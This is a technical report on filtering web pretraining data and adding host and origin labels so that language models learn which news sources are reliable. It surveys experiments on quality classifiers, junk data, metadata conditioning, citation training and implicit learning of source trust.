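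*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the classifier used for FineWeb-Edu. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression was trained to predict Llama 3's scores from those numbers. On 50,000 held-out pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at a threshold of 3. That figure measures agreement with Llama 3's scores, which may themselves be wrong.

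The classifier then scored all 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb collection (a token is a word or part of one), which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, another well-known data set, uses fastText, which is simpler and faster. FastText learns a set of numbers for each word, averages them over the page and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. The developer keeps the pages whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

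Neither method can check facts. The FineWeb-Edu instructions, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints, base the score on how useful a page would be for teaching schoolchildren. A page can get its first point for basic information on an educational topic even if it also contains advertising. Changing "played in 67 games" to "played in 76 games" in an obituary would hardly affect the embedding or the score. A clear, well-organised explanation of a false medical claim could easily score higher than an accurate four-line report of a football transfer, which would be of little use to a teacher.

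In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much style alone affects the scores that classifiers give web pages. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, told it to keep the information the same, and ran three classifiers on both versions. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by about 0.4. The rewriting moved about 5% to 7% of pages over the usual threshold of 3, depending on the classifier.

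People also scored 100 pages by the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. These were pages where rewriting had changed the classifier's score most, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The experiment did not test false pages. But content farms produce filler with the same kind of program that did the rewriting, and they can ask it for any style.

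### One score for a whole portal, and the price of finer ones

Lin and colleagues left twelve domains, including msn.com and yahoo.com, out of their analysis because people don't usually think of them as news sites. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the best available list doesn't cover the pages that matter most here.

Even a rating for msn.com would not help much. The invented portal is 82% accurate overall, so any single cut-off either keeps all 180 false claims in every 1,000 or removes all 820 true ones. The same problem affects low-quality domains that carry good items. Lin and colleagues point out that such domains often republish Associated Press stories.

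Scoring by origin takes almost no work when the origin is on an existing list, because the developer only has to look it up. But licences can limit what the developer may publish. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of its ratings and none in their merged scores, so a developer who wants to release a labelled data set would probably need a different source.

Origins that nobody has rated take much longer to score. If a fact-checker needs half an hour per claim and checks 200 claims per site, each site takes 100 hours. At that rate, the 3,749 AI content farms in NewsGuard's July count would take about 375,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of one person's work, and many of the sites would be gone before anyone checked them.

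A cheaper approach is to start from the average for that kind of source and adjust it as evidence comes in. If the average is *m*, and the developer counts it as equal to *k* checked claims, then after checking *n* claims and finding *t* of them true, the estimate is:

(*k* × *m* + *t*) / (*k* + *n*)

For a new machine-written site, with *m* at 50% and *k* at 20, the estimate rises to 19/30, or 63%, if 9 of its first 10 claims turn out to be true. If 180 of 200 are true, it rises to 86%. The formula keeps a few lucky claims from giving an unknown site a score like that of Reuters.

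A small classifier can score each item separately at an affordable cost, but the score measures style. A large language model could be reserved for items from portals. If these made up 1% of a collection the size of FineWeb-Edu, scoring them would cost about $460,000, based on LittleLearner's estimate. The model could catch garbled text, implausible claims and errors about well-known facts. It could not determine whether there had been a shooting in Bridgeton on Christmas Day unless it also searched for other reports, which would cost more.

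### Whether to filter at all

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge most developers' assumption that removing poor text improves a model. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
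| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb after removing duplicates and applying the fastText filter | 2.1% |

They then trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times if that helped. They measured each model's average loss across three collections of fairly clean English that it had not seen. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

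For the smallest model, filtering was clearly better. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. DCLM-Baseline kept only 2.1% of the sample, so the researchers also tested it with 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

They also deliberately added junk to the training data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, and real documents with their words shuffled even helped. A shuffled document still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large model seems able to use that without picking up the bad grammar. Junk harms small models more because they have less capacity.

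How soon this matters in practice depends on computing power. In further runs with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, the amount of training needed to beat RefinedWeb grew quickly with the size of the sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times fewer, and expect filtering to remain important while computing power is scarce.

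None of the five filters checks who published a page or whether its content is true. Loss doesn't measure truth either, since a model can predict news stories very well while repeating false claims from them as fact. The paper makes an exception for harmful data such as "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data". Its example is a model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it.

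Mohri and colleagues argue that text contradicting correct answers is rare in Common Crawl. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither, but supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject.

Some filler, such as the Bridgeton story, fits the exception well. Unlike an exam question about the capital of France, which thousands of pages answer, the story describes a shooting that did not happen and that hardly any pages discuss. The archive ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text, and the researchers say it is unclear whether more such text would do harm.

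Other filler doesn't fit this pattern. The Brandon Hunter obituary was so garbled that a large model could probably learn to treat it as a different kind of text, much as it does with shuffled words. Press releases and reworded copies of sound reporting contain many true claims.

An appendix to the paper helps to show when a filter is worthwhile. In its simplified model, the confidence that a trained model puts in an answer equals the share of similar training examples that give that answer. Call the share of correct examples *p*, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the correct examples and a fraction *b* of the false ones. The correct share after filtering is:

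*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The filter helps only if *b* is smaller than *a*. In an invented example, 60% of the items about some event are correct. A style classifier might keep 80% of the false items, which are polished filler, but only 60% of the correct ones, which are terse agency reports. The correct share would then fall to 53%. A filter based on the items' origins that keeps 90% of the correct items and 30% of the false ones would raise that share to 82%. When every item about an event is false, as with Bridgeton, removing them leaves the model with no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

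### The case that junk does harm

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models that had already finished training and trained them further on posts from Twitter (now X), mixing junk with better posts in different proportions. Each mixture had about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model the same short round of instruction fine-tuning.

They defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by content. In the engagement version, junk posts were short and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts were long and had none. In the content version, junk posts were those GPT-4o mini classified as conspiracy theories, clickbait, misinformation or promotion, and its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning,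 and on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Engagement: science | Engagement: long texts | Content: science | Content: long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When junk was selected by engagement, scores fell steadily as the dose increased. The models increasingly answered without reasoning first, and further fine-tuning on ten times as many instructions did not fully repair the damage. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of 4 to 7 billion parameters lost much less on the science questions, about 4 points each.

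Junk chosen by content is much closer to filler, and raising its share of the training data did no clear damage until the data was all junk. A mixture with 80% junk did about as well as one with none. Portals contain a good deal of ordinary reporting, so this is mildly reassuring.

Some of the harm also came from the extra training itself. The original model scored 77.2 on the science questions, and the model trained on junk scored 57.2. The same amount of further training on ordinary cleaned web pages lowered the score to 66.6, roughly half as large a fall. These tests all measure reasoning, safety and personality, not whether the models had come to believe the claims in the posts.

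The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different stages of training. Mohri and colleagues trained models from scratch, with junk spread through a large and varied sample. Xing and colleagues further trained finished models on concentrated junk, which is closer to updating a model with a month of fresh news. The sensible policy is to be fairly tolerant of odd text in the main training run and much stricter in late updates.

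The strongest candidates for removal on a portal are machine-written items that no independent report supports and reworded copies of articles already in the data. A low style score is a weak reason to drop an item whose origin is well traced, and a press release can stay as long as the model can tell that it is one. Some known filler may also be worth keeping, so that the model can recognise the sites that publish it when a search tool returns their stories.

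## Putting source labels into the training text

Even after filtering, a training set contains text from many sources, and without labels a model can only infer each text's source from the text itself. Developers can add a source label to each training example, which is provenance metadata that the model reads along with the text. The web address is the easiest label to add because crawlers usually store it with the page.

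### What a labelled record looks like

In the simplest version, the site's domain goes on a line above the document. For the Kentucky station's copy of the NPR report, the record would begin like this:

```
URL: www.wuky.org

Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates
...
```

Pretraining lowers the model's loss. For a document made up of words *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is:

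loss without a label = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier words)

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. With a label *c* in front, the formula becomes:

loss with a label = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *c*, earlier words)

The sum still runs over the document's words only, so the model reads the label but isn't trained to predict it. To train the model on the label as well, a developer adds the term −log *p*(*c*). This teaches the model little, because the label comes before any of the text that could help predict it. If the label goes at the end, the extra term is −log *p*(*c* | document), and the model is trained to predict the source from the writing.

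Source labels could affect how a model treats each source because they let it learn different predictions for different sources. If the false News 24 story about Coca-Cola's Super Bowl sponsorship carries a label, training on it mainly changes what the model predicts after similar sentences from News 24, rather than after any similar sentence. The separation is only partial because the same weights produce the predictions for every source, so whether labels change which claims the model treats as true has to be tested separately.

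People don't start their questions with a source label, so the model also has to work without one. The developer can either end pretraining with a stage on unlabelled text, called the cooldown, or leave the label blank on a random tenth of the documents throughout pretraining.

Training software also packs several short documents into one long sequence, and by default the model can attend from one document to the one before it. The model can then associate a label with the text of an adjacent document. The usual remedy is to block attention across document boundaries. For a portal, this requires making each item a separate document, with boundaries between them.

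### The junk-data experiment

Much of the early evidence for labels came from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with facts such as birth date, university and employer, and calculated how many bits a model had stored per parameter. The models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training, and about 2 when it appeared 1,000 times.

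They then diluted the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, so the same person rarely appeared twice. In some runs, they also put a special symbol at the start of every useful biography. The table shows how much storage of the useful facts fell compared with clean data in which each fact appeared 100 times.

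| Appearances of each useful fact | With junk | With junk and a symbol on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold loss | 2-fold loss |
| 300 | 3-fold loss | No loss |
| 600 | 1.5-fold loss | Not given |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold loss | Not given |

A model with 100 million parameters would therefore store roughly 100 million bits from clean data, 5 million with junk added, and 50 million with both junk and the symbol. The lower rows understate the diluted models' losses because every row uses clean data with 100 appearances as the baseline. Compared with clean data with 1,000 appearances, the loss in the last row is about 2.6-fold.

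Nothing in the training marked the symbol as a sign of quality. The model could learn that it was one because the facts that followed it were repeated, while the junk facts were not. When the junk seven eighths of the data came from only 1,000 people, and so was repetitive too, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did from clean data.

The junk in this experiment consisted of facts about other people, which were not false and never contradicted the useful biographies. The experiment therefore measured how junk and useful text compete for the model's memory, not whether the model learns which sources to trust. A symbol that marks recurring facts may also be a poor guide to quality on the web, where content farms publish the same story many times.

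Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that domain names could serve as the symbol in real training data. Later experiments tested this on web pages but measured scores on standard tests instead of counting stored facts, so they are follow-ups rather than replications.

### Web addresses as labels

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo, which puts each document's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training and uses unlabelled text for the last 10%. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. The latter needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data to reach the same score.

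The one-point gain and the one-third saving in training text are two measures of the same result. Scores rise slowly late in training, so even a small improvement normally takes a lot more text. The gain was uneven across the ten tests. Scores on one test of elementary science questions rose by 5.2 points, about half of the total improvement, and scores on three tests fell.

TruthfulQA, the test closest to this subject, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2 to 38.5, but slightly lowered the scores of the models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These results give little reason to think that web addresses alone make a model more truthful.

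Gao and colleagues then varied the labels and the cooldown:

| Labels during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain on all text, no cooldown | 50.3 |
| Domain on a random 90% of the text | 56.4 |
| Domain, then a 10% cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Full address, then cooldown | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", then cooldown | 56.2 |
| A random string for each domain, then cooldown | 56.7 |
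| Domain for the commonest sites, "unknown" for the rest, then cooldown | 56.4 |
| A short topic written by a language model, then cooldown | 56.6 |

Without a cooldown, the model did much worse than one that had never seen a label. A 20% cooldown worked as well as 10%, and 30% was slightly worse. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. The researchers ran each experiment once and estimated the noise by repeating the last tenth of one run with different data. The average score varied by only about 0.1, but those runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so the true variation is probably larger.

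In the most informative variant, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's domain with its own random string, and the benefit was unchanged. The model therefore didn't need to recognise "wikipedia.org" as the name of an encyclopedia, only to know which documents came from the same site. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to concentrate on useful sources, or that it may organise the text better without learning which groups are good. Only the first would help it judge which sources to trust, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

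The "unknown" variant is relevant to items whose origin nobody can trace. It kept the names of only the most common 0.2% of addresses, which covered 42% of the text, and still achieved most of the gain. Labels can apparently be useful even when they are missing for more than half of the text.

Source labels can also affect a model's answers after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of common-sense questions, the MeCo model answered 60.9% of them correctly, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts. When the researchers instead used a made-up but plausible quiz site for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, the average score over all ten tests rose from 56.7 to 57.2. These sites had never published anything, so their names alone improved the answers. This is useful to a developer who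 wants careful answers, but worrying if the name is chosen by somebody who runs a content farm.

### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses, quality scores and topics as labels for training text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, placing each label between two special markers and leaving it blank on 10% of the text. A model trained with full addresses matched the final score of a model trained without labels after only 60 billion tokens. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training, and adding either to the address removed its benefit.

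The gain appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples before each question. With the question alone, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. The researchers also tried MeCo itself, with its cooldown, and could not reproduce the improvement. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software may be responsible.

The quality scores in that comparison were unlikely to help because they allowed only three possible labels for the entire web sample. They were the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores rounded to whole numbers, and the data set had a cut-off of 3.

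A follow-up with finer labels reached a different result. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same set-up but gave the quality score to one decimal place, and had a language model describe topics freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. They also tried labels at the end of the text, where the model had to predict them. These are average scores on nine tests, with five worked examples in each prompt:

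| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank symbols | 47.1 | Not tested |

Putting fine-grained quality scores before the text saved as many training tokens as putting the web address there. The model reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Putting labels after the text saved about 20% at best. The model trained to predict the fine-grained score did so accurately, but this helped it little on other tasks. *Beyond URLs* suggests that its training focused too much on predicting the score.

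In the last row, five meaningless symbols, identical on every document, produced nearly half as much gain as the address. The researchers found that the model's attention to the symbols varied with the quality of the text, so it had apparently learned something about quality without being given quality labels. Part of the benefit of source labels may therefore come from the extra symbols rather than from information about the source.

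The two groups also disagree about how much of the address matters. In MeCo, the domain did as well as the full address. In *Beyond URLs*, the domain alone scored 47.2, the rest of the address 46.9 and the two together 47.7. The rest of an address often describes the topic, which would explain why it helps with prediction, but it is weak evidence of reliability.

### Why short prompts can suffer

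In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of prompt length in an artificial language. They generated strings of symbols by applying grammar rules at five levels, with a choice between two sets of rules at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the choice at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings carried the label, and the rest had blanks in its place.

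The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Levels in the training label | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

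Models trained with labels did about as well as the unlabelled model or slightly better when given 25 or 50 symbols, but those trained on detailed labels almost always failed when given five. The average next-symbol loss was the same for all four models, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the problem.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the failure by splitting a prediction into two steps. A model without a label has to infer the probable label from the prompt and then predict the answer that goes with it:

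*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | prompt, label) × *p*(label | prompt)

Training with labels makes the first factor easier to learn, because the label identifies the group each text belongs to. But it gives the model less practice at the second factor, which is inferring the group without a label.

Suppose a model has learned about a football transfer from both agency reports and filler. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it continues an agency report and 20% of the time when it continues filler. If the prompt makes an agency report 95% likely and filler 5% likely, the probability of a correct answer is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. If the prompt doesn't indicate the source and the model treats both as equally likely, the probability is 55%.

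The results from *URLs Help, Topics Guide* fit this account, since the benefit in that paper depended on worked examples in the prompt. The exact threshold won't carry over, because five symbols in an artificial grammar aren't equivalent to five English words. But people often ask chatbots one-line questions, so a developer should test labelled models on short questions as well as on standard tests with examples.

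Higuchi and colleagues also measured how closely the models' confidence in the next symbol matched their accuracy, and found no significant difference between training with and without labels. This measures calibration on the symbols of an invented language, not on claims from sources of differing reliability. The experiments with web addresses measured training speed, test scores and steering, so none of this work shows that a labelled model has calibrated trust.

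### Teaching a model to name the document

Labels can also help a model identify the source of an answer, which would be useful on its own because a program could then look up that source's reliability. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and then fine-tuned the model to cite the right one after each answer.

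The researchers generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people. One document included the sentence "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams" and had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from pieces of the surnames in it. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a small existing model, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of them and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could cite only identifiers that existed.

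The position of the identifier made a large difference. With one identifier at the start or end of each document, the model learned most of the facts but could rarely name the right document. The researchers think the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. Putting the identifier at the start also made the answers less accurate, probably because the model had learned to expect an identifier and the questions didn't have one.

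With the identifier after every sentence, the model got 88.8% of the answers right, and its first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of those. But this added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Another version added less text by putting one identifier at the end of each document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This gave reasonable citations and harmed English prediction less, but every answer took longer to generate. In all versions, the researchers had to block attention across document boundaries, because otherwise the model learned to link facts with the identifier of a neighbouring document.

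Real text proved much harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on documents with the title at the end got only 2.4% of its citations right on questions about scientific papers. Repeating the title throughout the text raised this to 2.5%.

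The researchers then generated practice material in both directions: some questions named a document and asked for its contents, while others required an answer that combined several documents and cited each one. This extra text was seven times as long as the original documents, and it raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents.

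A further test helps explain the difference. After training with titles at the end, the model could name a fictional document 27% of the time when it saw the full text, but only 8% of the time when it saw a question and its own answer. Repeating the same training raised accuracy with the full text to 75% but lowered accuracy with the question and answer to 6%. The model had memorised the titles without learning to use them. With the practice material, it named the document 95% of the time from the full text and 54% of the time from the question and answer.

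Both studies assumed each document had one identifier. Khalifa and colleagues put every fact in exactly one document, and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates before training. A developer working with portals would have to group syndicated copies, or the model would learn dozens of competing names for one Reuters story. Giving all the copies one identifier, based on their group and its origin, would avoid this. Producing the practice material for every item on the web would be impractical, but a developer could limit it to origins that users are likely to ask about.

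### When the address names the wrong publisher

A web address identifies the host. That was probably enough for most sites in the URL experiments, because the host was also the publisher. None of the 50 most common hosts in DCLM-Baseline is a portal like MSN or NewsBreak, and even the largest, English Wikipedia, supplied only about 0.25% of the documents.

On an aggregator page, the Reuters report, the mattress advertisement and the machine-written celebrity story would all carry the same label. A model that relied only on the label would again assign 82% trust to everything on the invented portal.

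The label can also credit the wrong source. In the sample record above, the model associates everything it learns from NPR's reporting with the Kentucky station. If the station also ran weaker material of its own, the borrowed reports would make that material look more reliable.

### A label with host and origin

A better record gives both the site that showed the item and the publisher that produced it:

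```
Host: www.wuky.org
Origin: NPR

Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates
...
```

This label groups NPR's reports together wherever they appear and separates them from the host's own articles. The host is still worth including because some sites alter what they republish, and an NPR story that a portal has reworded may deserve a different level of trust from one on NPR's site.

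No experiment described here has tested a label that combines host and origin. Neither of the studies that added quality scores or topics to web addresses found a lasting benefit, which is some reason to doubt that the combined label would help. Host and origin may combine better because they give different information, but a developer should compare the two-part label with the origin alone before using it at scale.

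Origins will often be missing. Suppose that on the invented portal, tracing fails for 10% of the claims from reporting, 20% of those from promotion and 60% of those from filler. The labels would then divide each 1,000 claims like this:

| Origin in the label | Claims | True | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news publisher | 540 | 513 | 95% |
| An advertiser or press office | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| A known content farm | 60 | 30 | 50% |
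| Unknown | 200 | 137 | 68.5% |

"Unknown" is now a useful label with its own accuracy rate, which is lower than the portal's average of 82% because filler is harder to trace. That rate depends on the tracing software. If a new version started dropping agency credits, many more good reports would be labelled "unknown", and the model would trust the label too little. The developer therefore needs to use the same tracing method when the model reads live pages, or retrain the model when the method changes.

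The label "unknown" should also look different from a blank. A blank means the developer removed the label so that the model could practise without one, and it should occur equally often for every origin. If both cases were marked the same way, the model would learn to trust untraceable items too much.

Forged origins are more dangerous because they name a source with a good reputation. Suppose 200 of the portal's claims come from Reuters and 190 of them are true. A content farm then falsely credits Reuters for 30 of its own claims, half of which are true. Now 205 of the 230 claims labeled Reuters are true, so the label's accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. A model that learned this figure would rate the real reports 6 percentage points too low and the forgeries 39 points too high.

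The developer can limit the damage by recording how the software established the origin. If a signed credential or a matching story on Reuters's own site confirms that 160 of the real claims came from Reuters, the developer can label those "Reuters, confirmed", and their accuracy stays at 95%. The other 40 real claims and the 30 forgeries get "Reuters, credit only", with an accuracy of 76%. The forgeries still get more trust than they deserve, but they no longer lower the accuracy of the label on the confirmed reports.

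Forgers can also imitate the label. A page might contain the line "Origin: Reuters" in its text, and the experiment with invented quiz sites suggests that a convincing name alone can change a model's answers. The developer's software should therefore put labels between special markers that only it can write, and remove any copies of those markers from the page's own text.

The cooldown, the last stage of pretraining, has no labels, so nothing in it marks filler as different from reporting. Gao and colleagues took their cooldown text from the same collection as the rest of their training text. For a training set with many portal items, it would be safer to draw the cooldown only from confirmed origins with good records and keep the filler in the labelled part of training.

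## Testing whether training made the model believe reliable sources more

A model trained with source labels can still repeat a content farm's claims as readily as a news agency's. To find out whether the labels worked, a developer has to teach the model new claims from several sources and then see which claims it relies on. Researchers say a model internalises a statement when it treats it as true when answering later questions.

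### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced most of the names in a set of facts about 4,000 famous people with random strings called aliases, then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the result.

Some training examples were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

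In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers said that abc lived in the UK. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn the difference only by comparing separate examples.

The second stage had definitions of new people under both tags, but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how it used them. Because the second stage had no answers to predict, using one kind more did not lower the loss. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed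 how the model learned from later text.

They describe the gap as "small but significant". It persisted across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases, and it was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which is encouraging because current models are far larger.

The direct test showed the effect only when the person's name came last in the definition, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A developer should therefore state each test claim in several word orders. The effect also weakened with larger batches (more examples per weight update), although the model then learned everything less well. Pretraining usually uses large batches, so the effect may be weaker there.

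The researchers added new definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen. In the direct test, the model internalised these better than definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on both stages together. The direct-test result is worrying for portals, where new content farms keep appearing with labels that no model has seen.

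The researchers also tested whether the model stores which tag a definition had. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. With the standard word order, the probe could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. If the same is true of news, telling a trained model that a source has turned out to be unreliable may have little effect on the claims it has already learned from that source.

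A more likely explanation is that learning a new definition with the reliable tag also moved the model towards the right answers. Each training example shifts the weights in some direction. After the first stage, new definitions with the reliable tag shifted them in directions closer to those produced by the matching answers than definitions with the unreliable tag did. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests instead that the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the other training data.

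### When a source is only partly reliable

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less consistent. In one version, definitions with the good tag were right for 95% of people and definitions with the bad tag for 5%. The model ignored the tags when both were right half the time, and treated the two tags more differently as they became more informative. At 95%, it internalised wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct ones with the bad tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the wrong definitions.

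In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on two contradictory descriptions of each of 60 fictitious chatbots, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unlabelled descriptions that agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20.

| How often TechNews was right | How often the model followed TechNews |
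|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A model that always follows TechNews, the better source, gets 75% of its answers right, while one that follows it only 75% of the time gets 62.5% right (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Following TechNews 92% of the time is therefore not necessarily a sign of too much trust. Counting answers shows which source a model prefers, but its confidence has to be measured separately.

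In both experiments, the bad source was wrong exactly as often as the good one was right. Hosts differ much less in accuracy. The invented portal is right 82% of the time, and a competitor with a similar mixture might be right 78% of the time, so a model would gain little from distinguishing them by host label. It would gain more from origin labels, because accuracy differs far more between reporting and filler.

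A good host label could even do harm. If 95% of a site's items are sound, the model may learn to rely on the label so heavily that it internalises the unsound 5% too, as it did with wrong definitions under the good tag.

### What happens without labels

Much web text will never have a reliable label, so it matters whether a model tends towards the truth without one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they were coherent, following a single false rule for each type of problem.

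Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible error))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The table shows the results. Its coherent column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length.

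| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, coherent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

The largest model moderately favoured the correct solution over random errors, but not over a coherent false rule. The low shares for the smallest models don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on a related set of only correct solutions scored just 64.1%.

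The usual pairwise test measures how often the model rates the correct solution as more likely than one particular error. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers and the model has no preference for the truth. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, so the model gets every comparison right even though it has only copied the training frequencies. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise result was 37 points above chance, while the correct answer's share was only 9 points above.

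This flaw led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims from the first version of the paper. The first was that models filter out false systems more strongly when these take more information to describe. In the supporting experiment, moving from one false rule to two had raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%. The second was that models slightly prefer coherent errors to the truth. This apparent preference turned out to come from the shorter wording of the false solutions. The third was that the effect appears at every model size.

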